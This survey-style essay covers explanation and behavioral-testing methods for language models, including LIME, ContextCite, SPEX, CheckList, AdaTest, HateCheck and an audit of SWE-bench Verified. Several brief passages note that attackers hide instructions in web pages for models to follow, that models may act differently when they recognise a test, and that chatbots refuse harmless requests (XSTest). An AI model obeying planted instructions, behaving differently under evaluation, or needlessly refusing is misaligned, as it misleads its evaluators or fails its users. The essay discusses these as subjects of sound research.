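The usual solution is to keep the original response and measure its probability under the model after the removal. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. Suppose a three-token response has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.36. If removing a sentence from the input changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the product falls to 0.036, which means the sentence made the response ten times more probable.

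The probability of a fixed response depends on its wording as well as its meaning. If the original response was "Paris is the capital" and removing a sentence from the prompt made the model more likely to write "The capital is Paris", the original would become less probable even though the answer was the same. Researchers can instead compare the meanings of the responses generated with and without the sentence, but they then need another model to judge the similarity. Measuring the probability of a response also requires access to the model's probabilities, not only its text.

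Deleting words can also break a sentence's grammar. Without "fails", the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "Her acting never to impress". The change in the model's output may then reflect the broken grammar more than the importance of the missing word. Removing whole sentences does less damage, although it can still remove the name that a later "she" refers to.

Long prompts also make LIME expensive. With the 5,000 perturbations used in the LIME paper, explaining one response to a 2,000-token prompt would take up to 10 million input tokens, or $40 at an assumed price of $4 per million. If words are deleted, the cost might be nearer $20, because LIME's sampling scheme removes about half the prompt on average. Replacing words with placeholders keeps the prompt at its full length, so it doesn't bring this saving.

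### ContextCite: tracing a statement to its source

The best case for attribution in language models comes from asking the narrower question of which part of a document led the model to write a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) answers it with a method closely based on LIME. The method keeps each sentence of the document with a probability of one half and removes the rest. It then measures the model's probability of generating the original statement, given the question, the remaining sentences and the part of the response that precedes it.

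It then fits a linear surrogate with Lasso, giving each sentence a weight. The surrogate predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. Log-odds can take any value, so this avoids impossible predictions such as the score of −0.4 in the earlier example.

ContextCite needs few runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 altered copies of the document and found two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate worked well.

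Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. The simpler measure removes the $k$ sentences with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the response falls. With $R$ for the response, $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the document and $C_{-k}$ for the document without those sentences, this is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

In the three-token example, the fall would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. The other measure tests whether the scores correctly rank the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

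The ContextCite paper tested its method on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for summarization and question answering. Even with only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and using the model's attention weights. Attention weights came close for Llama but did badly for Phi.

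ContextCite also helped find instructions that attackers hide in web pages for language models to follow. It ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time. Giving Llama only the highest-ranked sentences improved its answers and helped it check whether they were correct.

These scores identify the sentences that caused a statement, but those sentences may not support it. If the model misread a sentence, ContextCite should identify that sentence, and a person can spot the mistake. An ordinary citation method might find nothing to cite, because nothing in the document supports the claim. But a source that influenced a statement only through earlier parts of the response may get a low score, because ContextCite keeps those parts fixed.

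ContextCite probably succeeds because the user wants to know what would happen without a passage, and the method removes the passage to find out. This is much closer to the direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend than to a general account of why the model behaves as it does.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX: words that work together

Adding up separate effects works less well for words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods like LIME give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, just as LIME did with "not" and "bad".

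SPEX gives scores to combinations as well as single words. It writes the model's output as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k)$$

Here $m$ records which words are present, $k$ is a set of words, and $F(k)$ is the score of that set. The exponent $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts how many words of the set are present, so adding or removing one of them flips the sign of the term.

For the invented review, the empty set scores 0.5, "not" scores −0.15, "bad" scores 0, and the pair scores 0.25. When both words are present, the score for "not" changes sign and contributes +0.15, and the pair contributes +0.25. Added to the empty set's 0.5, these give the correct total of 0.9. LIME's linear surrogate was off by exactly the pair's 0.25 in every case, and including the pair raises $R^2$ from 0.26 to 1.

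A prompt with 100 words has $2^{100}$ possible sets of words, so SPEX can't check them all. It assumes that only a few sets matter and finds them using a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. SPEX hides words in patterns chosen so that each important set changes the output in a distinctive way, then uses those changes to identify the words in the set. Earlier methods for scoring combinations could handle about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000.

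Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as $R^2$ on 10,000 new random perturbations of each input. On three datasets of movie reviews and questions about text, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score features separately. For one question with 128 sentences of context, its highest-ranked combination was the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

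They also examined a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model has to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that both uses, in combination with "pulling" and "lever", made the model less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading toward the people. That is a sensible guess from a single example, and rewriting the puzzle without those words would test it more directly.

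SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination of features matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on randomly masked prompts, then extracts the important combinations from the trees.

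Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than a linear surrogate fitted with Lasso. Removing the features it identified also changed the model's output over 20% more. With the same limited number of runs, the original SPEX often did no better than the linear surrogate. SHAP did much worse. Butler and colleagues note that its $R^2$ could be below zero, which means always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

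The table compares the cost of explaining one response to a 2,000-token prompt divided into about 100 parts, using the same assumed price of $4 per million input tokens and ignoring savings from shorter prompts.

| Method | Runs of the model | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5,000 | 10 million | $40 |
| SPEX | 20,000 | 40 million | $160 |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000 | 4 million | $16 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 64,000 | $0.26 |

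At this price, running a CheckList test with 500 sentences of 20 tokens each would cost about four cents. The test measures something different from a $40 explanation of one response, but a developer could run it after every change to the model. Spending $40 on an explanation that often would be hard to justify.

### What a high faithfulness score measures

The perturbations used to test SPEX and ProxySPEX are much like those used to build the explanations. When each word has a 50% chance of being hidden, a 300-word review loses about 150 words, and almost none of the test inputs resemble anything a person would write. A high $R^2$ shows that the surrogate can predict the model's output on such text, but not that it can predict the effect of rewriting a sentence, which is usually what a user wants to know. ContextCite's tests have the same limitation, though a document with some sentences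 missing is a more realistic input.

A faithful surrogate may also be too complicated to understand. ProxySPEX needed scores for about 200 combinations to keep its full accuracy, while people in the LIME experiments saw six or ten words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading the combinations by hand can be slow. A user could look only at the top few, but faithfulness was measured for the whole set.

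*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes judging explanation methods by five increasingly demanding levels of evidence and names SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some of them. The criticism is notable because Bin Yu coauthored both SPEX and ProxySPEX. One level requires tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, to show where a method works and where it doesn't. The main experiments used three datasets for SPEX and four for ProxySPEX.

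## Do written tests find the failures that matter?

Running a model to answer a specific question about its behavior avoids much of the guesswork in reading attributions, but someone has to think of the question first. CheckList's user study found that its list of capabilities helps with this, although the list can't ensure that two people will write tests that are equally good at finding failures in the same capability.

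*A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the failures CheckList finds depend greatly on who writes the tests. Five annotators, all with knowledge equivalent to graduate courses in the field, used it to test a Microsoft system that detects offensive content. Each wrote 18 to 25 templates from the same guidelines. The model failed 38.0% of the cases from one annotator's templates and 20.1% of those from another's. On negation alone, it failed 2.6% of one annotator's cases and 18.3% of another's. One annotator wrote no tests for requests for unsafe information, such as how to make drugs, although the guidelines covered them.

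### A language model that proposes tests

Bhatt's annotators found it hard to write templates from scratch. Judging whether a finished test makes sense is much easier, and Ribeiro and Lundberg built AdaTest around this difference (*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, 2022). A language model writes the tests, and a person selects and organizes them.

The user starts with a topic, such as sensitive statements about identity, and a few example tests. AdaTest puts some of these (seven by default) into a prompt for GPT-3, which typically generates 25 to 150 similar ones. AdaTest runs the model under test on all of them and sorts them by a failure score, for example the probability of "negative" for a sentence that shouldn't be negative. The user looks at the top few, discards any that are invalid, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic. AdaTest builds the next prompt from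 the accepted tests, favoring those with high scores, so each round gets closer to sentences the model under test gets wrong.

One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly gave no chance of being positive. The user then accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28 probability of being positive), a similar sentence about Thai escargot (0.6), and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94). A person could have written the last sentence without help, but would have had no reason to expect the classifier to get it wrong after it got the first one right.

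Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten people with a background in machine learning. The participants tested Microsoft's sentiment service and the next-word suggestions of GPT-2, an older language model. They had eight minutes for each combination of topic and tool, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Microsoft's service had failed only 0% to 4% of CheckList's published tests on the same sentiment topics, yet participants found many failures. For example, the service labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

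A second study recruited 24 Americans with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective, a content moderation model, would label toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes typing into a page that showed the model's prediction after every keystroke, then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Practice may explain some of the difference, since AdaTest always came second, but the researchers estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

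These studies address only part of the coverage objection. The researchers chose the topics, so the results show that AdaTest finds more failures within a topic, but not that it suggests topics nobody had considered. The tester's knowledge still mattered. When people wrote statements on behalf of the other political side, reviewers from that side accepted them only half as often.

A case study gives better evidence about whether AdaTest helps people find new topics to test. A team at a software company was building a model to find tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used CheckList to look for bugs. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found failures on topics they hadn't thought of testing, with sentences like "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". The team had checked that swapping one name for another made no difference, but had never tried replacing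 a name with "I". This is only one team, and another hour with CheckList might also have found new failures.

AdaTest can be hard to steer because its suggestions resemble the tests a user already has. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added a box where users can ask for tests in plain words. They also watched six experts on algorithmic harm use this version, AdaTest++, and turned the experts' strategies into prompts that others could reuse.

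Six people from industry then spent half an hour each auditing either Microsoft's sentiment service or a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average and covered 26 topics. Rastogi and colleagues call this rate comparable to those in earlier studies, which were 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest. They note that the earlier tasks were simpler. The audit had no control group, so it can't show whether the additions helped.

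The audits are more informative about how people search. Two users who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic saved the questions it got wrong and ignored those it got right. Another, looking for bias against Mormons, asked only for sentences that expressed it. Without neutral sentences about Mormons, this user couldn't tell whether mentioning Mormons made any difference. Rastogi and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and a tool that puts likely failures at the top of the list probably encourages it.

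### When the expected answer is wrong

Some of the failures in these audits are debatable. When a user asked the bot which band was best, it said probably Radiohead. Rastogi and colleagues classed this as a harm because the bot seemed to favor Western culture. Another tester might call it a reasonable answer to a question about taste. AdaTest++ lets users mark a test "Not sure" instead of pass or fail, and the bot's auditors did so for about one test in eight.

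Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) took much more care over the right answers in *HateCheck*, a set of tests for models that detect hate speech. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations, most of which monitor and report online hate. This produced 59 candidate tests. They dropped any that needed context beyond a single text, or that covered cases where people disagree about what counts as hateful, as they often do about jokes.

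Of the 29 tests that remained, 18 contain hateful statements and 11 contain harmless ones that closely resemble them. "I love immigrants", for example, is paired with "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators labeled each of 3,901 cases, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. About 68% of the cases were hateful, so $P_e$ is roughly $0.68^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.56$. The reported kappa of 0.93 therefore means two annotators agreed on about 97% of cases. The researchers removed 22 cases where fewer than four annotators chose the intended label, and all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728. Annotators could also flag a case as unrealistic, and no case received more than one flag.

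Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, another commercial model called SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT trained on different collections of tweets. The table shows the percentage of cases each model labeled correctly.

| Cases | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
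| Harmless: "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: quoting hate to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Everything | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Labeling every case hateful would have scored 68.8%, better than either version of BERT. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on negated hate because it labeled almost everything harmless. Including both hateful and harmless cases makes these patterns visible. Bhatt and colleagues, by contrast, asked their annotators for offensive examples only, so a model that flagged everything would have passed all their tests.

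The result for people who quote hate to denounce it is a good example of a failure that matters. Several interviewees had raised this problem before the researchers wrote the test, and a moderation system with this fault would silence people who argue against hate. But HateCheck gained reliable labels by covering fewer kinds of content. It can't be used to measure how well a model handles jokes, for example, which moderators still have to judge.

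Even tests that experts have checked can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests that came with the original programmers' fix. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

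OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, in which at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

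The auditors selected these 138 problems because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Bad tests can make a model fail, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 if all the others were sound. An audit of failures would also tend to miss tests lenient enough to accept a wrong fix.

Even a flaw rate of 16.4% makes comparisons between the best models unreliable. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 83.6%, and the top score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't include, and correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced it. Those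 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top score rose in those six months.

OpenAI has a stake in how people interpret its models' failures, but it published examples that others can check, including original fixes that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

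### Training on the tests

The models had probably seen those fixes by accident, because the code is public. Developers also train on tests deliberately, by adding failed cases to the training data. The model may then pass without gaining the skill the test was meant to measure.

Luz de Araujo and Roth studied this by training models on part of a behavioral test suite and measuring their pass rates on the rest. They held out individual tests, classes of related tests, or an entire test type, such as all the invariance tests. A model that had learned to handle negation should pass a negation test it wasn't trained on.

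A model that had learned the task from ordinary data generalized poorly in some cases after further training on tests alone, and its average performance fell. Mixing ordinary examples with the tests reduced the damage, and some more sophisticated training methods led to better generalization. The results also varied between tests. Most methods improved the model on one reading comprehension test even though that test was held out of training.

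Bhatt and colleagues measured whether training on one person's tests helps with another's. They retrained their model five times, each time adding cases from one annotator's templates to the original training data. The average failure rate fell from 29.4% to 0.8% on new cases from the same templates, but only to 21.2% on the other annotators' templates. A developer with just one set of templates would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

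Results on other people's templates still improved in all 20 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 22.6 percentage points. Every test case was offensive, so some of the improvement could have come from a model simply flagging more text. Such overflagging seems unlikely for ordinary content, since precision on a separate test set of 10,000 examples hardly changed, but it remains possible for sentences like HateCheck's "No [group] deserves to die".

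To address this problem, Ribeiro and Lundberg search for new failures after every repair. In one example, they trained a sentiment model on neutral statements about immigration that it had wrongly labeled negative. The model then labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral, apparently having learned that anything about immigration is neutral. Another round of AdaTest exposed this, and adding the new failures to the training data corrected it.

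"Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models" tested AdaTest on two models based on RoBERTa, one for duplicate questions and one for sentiment, and counted a CheckList test as failed if the error rate was above 20%. The attempted repairs targeted six failed tests for each model and used either CheckList's own cases or cases from several rounds of AdaTest, always mixed with ordinary training data. Training on CheckList cases often made the models fail tests they had previously passed, while training on AdaTest cases rarely did. For duplicate questions, AdaTest repaired 11 tests, including some it hadn't targeted, and broke none.

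The table shows the effect on the duplicate-question model's accuracy. PAWS is a harder set of sentence pairs from a different source.

| Training data | Ordinary held-out questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.9% | 44.4% |
| With CheckList cases | 91.0% | 32.9% |
| With AdaTest cases | 91.1% | 53.8% |

The two repaired models score about the same on held-out data but are 21 points apart on PAWS. AdaTest's repeated searching seems to matter, not just its more varied sentences, because models trained on only the first round of its cases tended to break other tests too. That searching takes a person's time, and the CheckList repairs didn't include it.

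### The cost of new tests, models and languages

Bhatt's annotators produced five to seven templates an hour, and each needed between half a day and two days to write a full set. That is less work than most data collection, and running the tests takes few resources. Repairs take more, because Bhatt and colleagues retrained the model each time on its 481,000 original examples plus about 50,000 new ones. They also found no good way to decide when to stop testing, since a person can always write another template and a round that finds no bugs doesn't show that none remain.

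Developers can save work by reusing tests across models. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed a small set of tests against Microsoft's sentiment service, then ran it on Google's, where the tests for most topics immediately revealed failures. Google's service passed all the tests about immigration, but one more round of suggestions found that it labeled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. Amazon's service then passed the enlarged set, but another round found that it mishandled "I am a DREAMer", a term for people brought to the United States as children without legal status. Old tests are a useful starting point for a new model, but passing them is weak evidence when they were written to find another model's mistakes.

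Tests can carry over to a different task. Ribeiro and Lundberg adapted the sentiment tests to check commercial translation systems by translating each sentence into another language and back. "I don't recommend this dish" was translated correctly into Portuguese but came back as "I highly recommend this dish." In a separate session, a bilingual speaker with no technical background looked for translations that gave people the wrong gender, and found 32 with AdaTest and 4 without it.

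Writing tests in a new language still takes a fluent speaker, and Bhatt and colleagues found CheckList's multilingual features too limited to replace one. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). Each language has about as many cases as the English version, so the existing list of tests saved planning but not much writing.

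*Multilingual HateCheck* leaves out slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. This was one of the most revealing tests in English, where all four models got fewer than 40% of the cases right. The developers had to adapt the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet.

### What a failure rate can estimate

A developer usually wants to know how often a model will fail in use. If $p_k$ is the share of real inputs of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is how often the model fails on them, the overall rate is

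$$R = \sum_k p_k\, r_k$$

A test suite gives a rough estimate of $r_k$ for the kinds of input it covers, but not of $p_k$, because its authors chose how many cases of each kind to include. Its overall score can therefore be very misleading. Hateful posts make up 68.8% of HateCheck but only about 5% of the tweets used to train the two BERT models. Reweighting the results so that hateful posts count for 5% of the total reverses the ranking of the commercial models.

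| Share of hateful cases | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| 68.8%, as in HateCheck | 76.6% correct | 33.2% correct |
| 5%, as in the tweets | 50.3% correct | 82.7% correct |

The second row isn't an estimate of real accuracy either. HateCheck's harmless cases are written to resemble hate speech, while most harmless posts are about something else. A model that labeled everything harmless would also be right 95% of the time on the tweets, so a moderator would want to see the two figures separately.

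The estimate of $r_k$ can also be very inaccurate. BERT failed CheckList's sentences with negation at the end about ten times as often as real movie-review sentences containing negation, so a developer who used the CheckList figure for $r_k$ would predict about ten times as many errors on the review sentences as BERT actually makes.

A failure rate of zero has the same problem. If a developer draws $n$ inputs at random from real use and the model fails none of them, the true failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 500 inputs, the limit is 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply to 500 sentences from a few templates. Microsoft's service, for example, had failed none of CheckList's tests on one kind of negation, but AdaTest users found that it labeled "I didn't think the food was that good" positive. Röttger and colleagues similarly say that a good result on HateCheck shows only that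 the model lacks a particular weakness, and they recommend using the suite alongside held-out data from real posts.

Failure counts from AdaTest are even less suitable as estimates of how often a model fails, because the tool searches for failures and its users may throw away the passes. A valid failure does show that a fault exists, and a single one refutes a claim that a model always handles negation. Developers can also use a fixed set of tests to compare two models, or the same model before and after a repair, if nobody has trained a model on the tests. To find out how often users will meet the fault, a developer needs a random sample of what users type and a model that behaves the same way when it recognizes a test as it does in ordinary use.

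## What has lasted: use of the tools and influence on later model evaluation

Judged by downloads, LIME has lasted much better than CheckList. The package-tracking site DepScope counted 112,705 downloads of *LIME* in a week of May 2026. Its count a month earlier for CheckList, the package by Ribeiro and colleagues, was 713, and its *anchor-exp* page listed 213 for Anchors.

| | LIME | Anchors | CheckList |
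|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads in one week | 112,705 (May 2026) | 213 (April 2026) | 713 (April 2026) |
| Last release | June 2020 | September 2020 | May 2021 |
| Last change uploaded to GitHub | July 2024 | July 2022 | January 2024 |
| GitHub stars | 11,879 (May 2025) | 783 (April 2024) | 2,031 (April 2025) |
| Citations | 21,085 (May 2026) | 1,178 (March 2026) | about 760 (October 2025) |

The GitHub figures come from Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects. It counted 2,031 stars for CheckList and about six times as many for LIME, but LIME had 158 times as many downloads. A user stars a project once, as a bookmark, while every installation of the package counts as a download. Many people evidently found CheckList interesting enough to bookmark, but few of them install it now.

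PyPI, the public index of Python packages, doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The counts leave out installs from a copy already on the computer, for example, but include every install by an automated system that reinstalls everything each night. They also change a lot over time. A 2025 index gave the *LIME* package 217,407 downloads in a month, or about 51,000 a week, less than half the 2026 figure. A twofold difference between packages would therefore mean little, but noise is unlikely to explain a 158-fold difference.

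None of the three packages has had a release since 2021. LIME's last release came out in June 2020, a month after the CheckList paper. In the year before that 2025 index, LIME's users opened eight issues and four pull requests (proposed changes to the code), but nobody committed any changes. LIME has lasted as a finished tool that people keep installing, though no one is developing it.

The citation counts are weaker evidence, because they come from three different websites, and the sites used for LIME and CheckList don't name the database behind their counts. LIME has also had longer to collect citations. Since publication, the papers by Ribeiro and colleagues have averaged roughly 2,100 citations a year for LIME, 150 for Anchors and 140 for CheckList. LIME's total also includes citations from the many papers that criticize it.

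### Why downloads undercount CheckList

Producing a LIME explanation requires drawing perturbations, weighting them and fitting the surrogate, so it makes sense to import code that does this. A CheckList test is a list of sentences with a rule about the right answers, and any programmer can write one in a few lines with an ordinary testing tool. In CheckList's own user study, most of the benefit came from the written list of capabilities, which can be used without installing any software.

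The 213 weekly downloads of the original Anchors don't include people who run it through Alibi, an open-source library from the company Seldon. Alibi has its own version for images, text and tables, which builds on the code by Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME's total also leaves out people who use its port for R, a programming language popular with statisticians.

Downloads are therefore good evidence of which packages people run, but they are a poor guide to the ideas people use. Judged by package use, behavioral testing has not proved more durable than feature attribution.

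### Where LIME and Anchors remain in use

The LIME package works with classifiers of text, tables and images. It needs a probability for every class, such as a bank's credit model provides. Chatbots don't provide these probabilities, so most of the package's downloads probably have little to do with free-text language models.

Download counts don't show what kind of data people explain, but several signs suggest it is often tabular. The R port belongs to tidymodels, a family of packages for statistical modeling, where data usually come in rows and columns. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, illustrates Anchors with three hypothetical uses, all involving tables: loan decisions, diagnoses from temperature and blood counts, and hiring.

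The loan example also shows how easy it still is to misread a rule. An anchor explains a prediction the model has already made, so the rule that applicants with a credit score above 650 and a debt ratio below 0.4 are 95% likely to be approved would go to someone who had been approved. The example presents this rule as something applicants could use to improve their chances, but an applicant who was refused would get a rule about refusals.

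Public-sector code provides limited evidence of real use. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, part of a French government catalog of software, lists four projects that depend on LIME, including one on administrative requests, and none that depend on CheckList. It also counts 64 published packages that build on LIME and four that build on CheckList.

The evidence for LIME is least discouraging on tabular data. Hase and Bansal found a clear gain from LIME only on income data, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that it beat guessing on some tabular datasets but not on images. Continuing to use LIME on tabular data isn't unreasonable, though it may be partly habit.

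### Work that descends from CheckList

The case that CheckList has lasted rests on its influence, some of which is well documented. The clearest example is AdaTest, which Ribeiro later built with Lundberg to extend CheckList. HateCheck applied CheckList's framework of targeted tests to hate speech detection.

Industry also took up CheckList. KDnuggets' *Introducing the Testing Library for Natural Language Processing* (2023) opens its case for a new testing tool with CheckList's failure rates for the three commercial sentiment services, as evidence that "current" systems fail "often and miserably". Ribeiro and colleagues had measured those rates in November 2019, more than three years earlier, so the article was repeating old figures as a slogan. Still, the figures show where the motivation for the library came from.

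In a 2023 blog post, *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, Ribeiro and Lundberg applied CheckList to an application built on ChatGPT and decided that part of the original method had been wrong. CheckList assumed that developers know what people will use their system for, and helped them only with the next step, thinking of behaviors to test. "In hindsight, this was a terrible assumption," they write. In their experience, developers start with a vague sense of what they are building and discover the rest from users.

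They therefore added a step before CheckList's, in which a developer lists the ways people might use the application. The developer then writes tests for each use and searches for more failures like the ones that turn up. For their own example, an assistant that edits and answers emails, they had already listed six broad uses when ChatGPT suggested one they had missed, proposing ideas for how to reply. By adding this step, they conceded that a list of language skills isn't enough to plan tests for a language model. Such a list covers much of what could go wrong with a sentiment classifier, which has only one use. But a language model will attempt almost anything a user types, and a list of skills such as negation and coreference doesn't tell a developer that somebody will ask it to find the tasks in an email.

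### Work that resembles it

Many later evaluations resemble CheckList but were not much influenced by it. Contrast sets, for example, cannot have come from the published CheckList paper, because Matt Gardner and a large group of colleagues proposed them in April 2020, a month before it appeared. The people who built a dataset make small changes to its test examples, usually so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. This is close to a directional expectation test, and the two ideas have a common source, since Singh was an author of both papers.

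On Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, people try to write examples that fool the current best model. Researchers then train new models on those examples and repeat the process, a loop taken from earlier work on language inference. Unlike CheckList, Dynabench doesn't require testers to fill in a matrix of capabilities or list expected behaviors beforehand. BIG-bench (2022) is a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors, and many of the tasks test one narrow skill. It is more a very large benchmark than a set of software tests, because contributors mostly score models on tasks with known answers.

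HELM, Stanford's broad 2022 evaluation of language models, resembles CheckList in how it tests robustness. Its developers added typos and similar changes to inputs and checked whether performance held up, much as an invariance test does. Perez and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) used a language model to write large numbers of questions about another model's stated views and tendencies, a few months after AdaTest had used one to write tests. These similarities are not good evidence of influence, because perturbing inputs was common before 2020 and generating questions with a language model was an obvious thing to try in 2022.

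XSTest (2023) checks whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, and pairs them with requests that it should refuse. Paul Röttger led both XSTest and HateCheck, and both pair harmless cases with harmful ones. CheckList plausibly influenced XSTest through HateCheck, though a shared author and design are weaker evidence of influence than a shared test suite.

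The idea of behavioral testing spread widely in work on language models, but it is much harder to say how far it would have spread without CheckList. Feature attribution is also still used in this work, for example in ContextCite and SPEX.

### What to check when there is no label

CheckList's sentiment tests compare labels. To run them on a new model, a developer supplies four numbers for each sentence: the predicted label and the probabilities of negative, neutral and positive. The reading comprehension tests accept text, but the text is a short answer copied from a paragraph. Neither format suits a model that rewrites emails. There are many good ways to shorten an email, and comparing the output with one of them would mark nearly all the others as wrong.

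The package was more flexible than these tests. Ribeiro and colleagues let users write their own expectation function, a small program that receives the model's output and returns true or false, a number that is positive for a pass, or nothing if the test doesn't apply to the case. The function doesn't require a label. Testing free text required a different kind of expectation.

Ribeiro and Lundberg define a property as something every acceptable output must have, even when many different outputs would be acceptable. For example, if the instruction is to add a suitable emoji to a draft, the output should differ from the draft only by one or more emojis. If the instruction is to make the draft more concise, the output should be shorter and still contain everything important.

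Properties can also link several outputs, which gives free-text versions of CheckList's other two test types. For an invariance test, adding "please" or a typo to the instruction shouldn't change the content of the answer. For a directional expectation test, changing "make it more concise" to "make it much more concise" should change the answer in a known direction.

### Shortening an email

Suppose a user asks a model to shorten this invented email: "Hi Dana, I hope you had a lovely weekend. The budget meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday at 3pm. Could you send me the sales figures by noon on Wednesday? Thanks, Lee." It has 33 words and two facts Dana needs, the new meeting time and the deadline for the figures.

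Write $x$ for the email, $i$ for the instruction and $y = f(i,x)$ for the model's output. Three tests cover most of what the user wants:

- Length: $y$ has fewer words than $x$. A one-line program can check this.
- Facts: $y$ gives the new meeting time and the deadline. A program could search for "Thursday" and "noon", but it would fail an output that said "12pm", so this needs a reader who understands the text.
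- Stability: if $i'$ is a rewording of $i$, such as "Make this shorter" instead of "Shorten this email", then $f(i',x)$ contains the same facts as $f(i,x)$.

One possible output, A, is "The budget meeting is now Thursday at 3pm. Please send me the sales figures by Wednesday noon" (17 words). Another, B, is "The budget meeting is now Thursday at 3pm. Please send the sales figures" (13 words). B reads well but omits the deadline. The table shows how three models would do, depending on which output they give for each wording. The length and facts tests apply only to the first wording.

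| First wording | Second wording | Length | Facts | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | pass | pass | pass |
| A | B | pass | pass | fail |
| B | B | pass | fail | pass |

The length test passes every time, and anyone relying on it alone would prefer B. The stability test does not detect the last model's fault because that model is consistently wrong. The second model would look perfect to a developer who tried only one wording.

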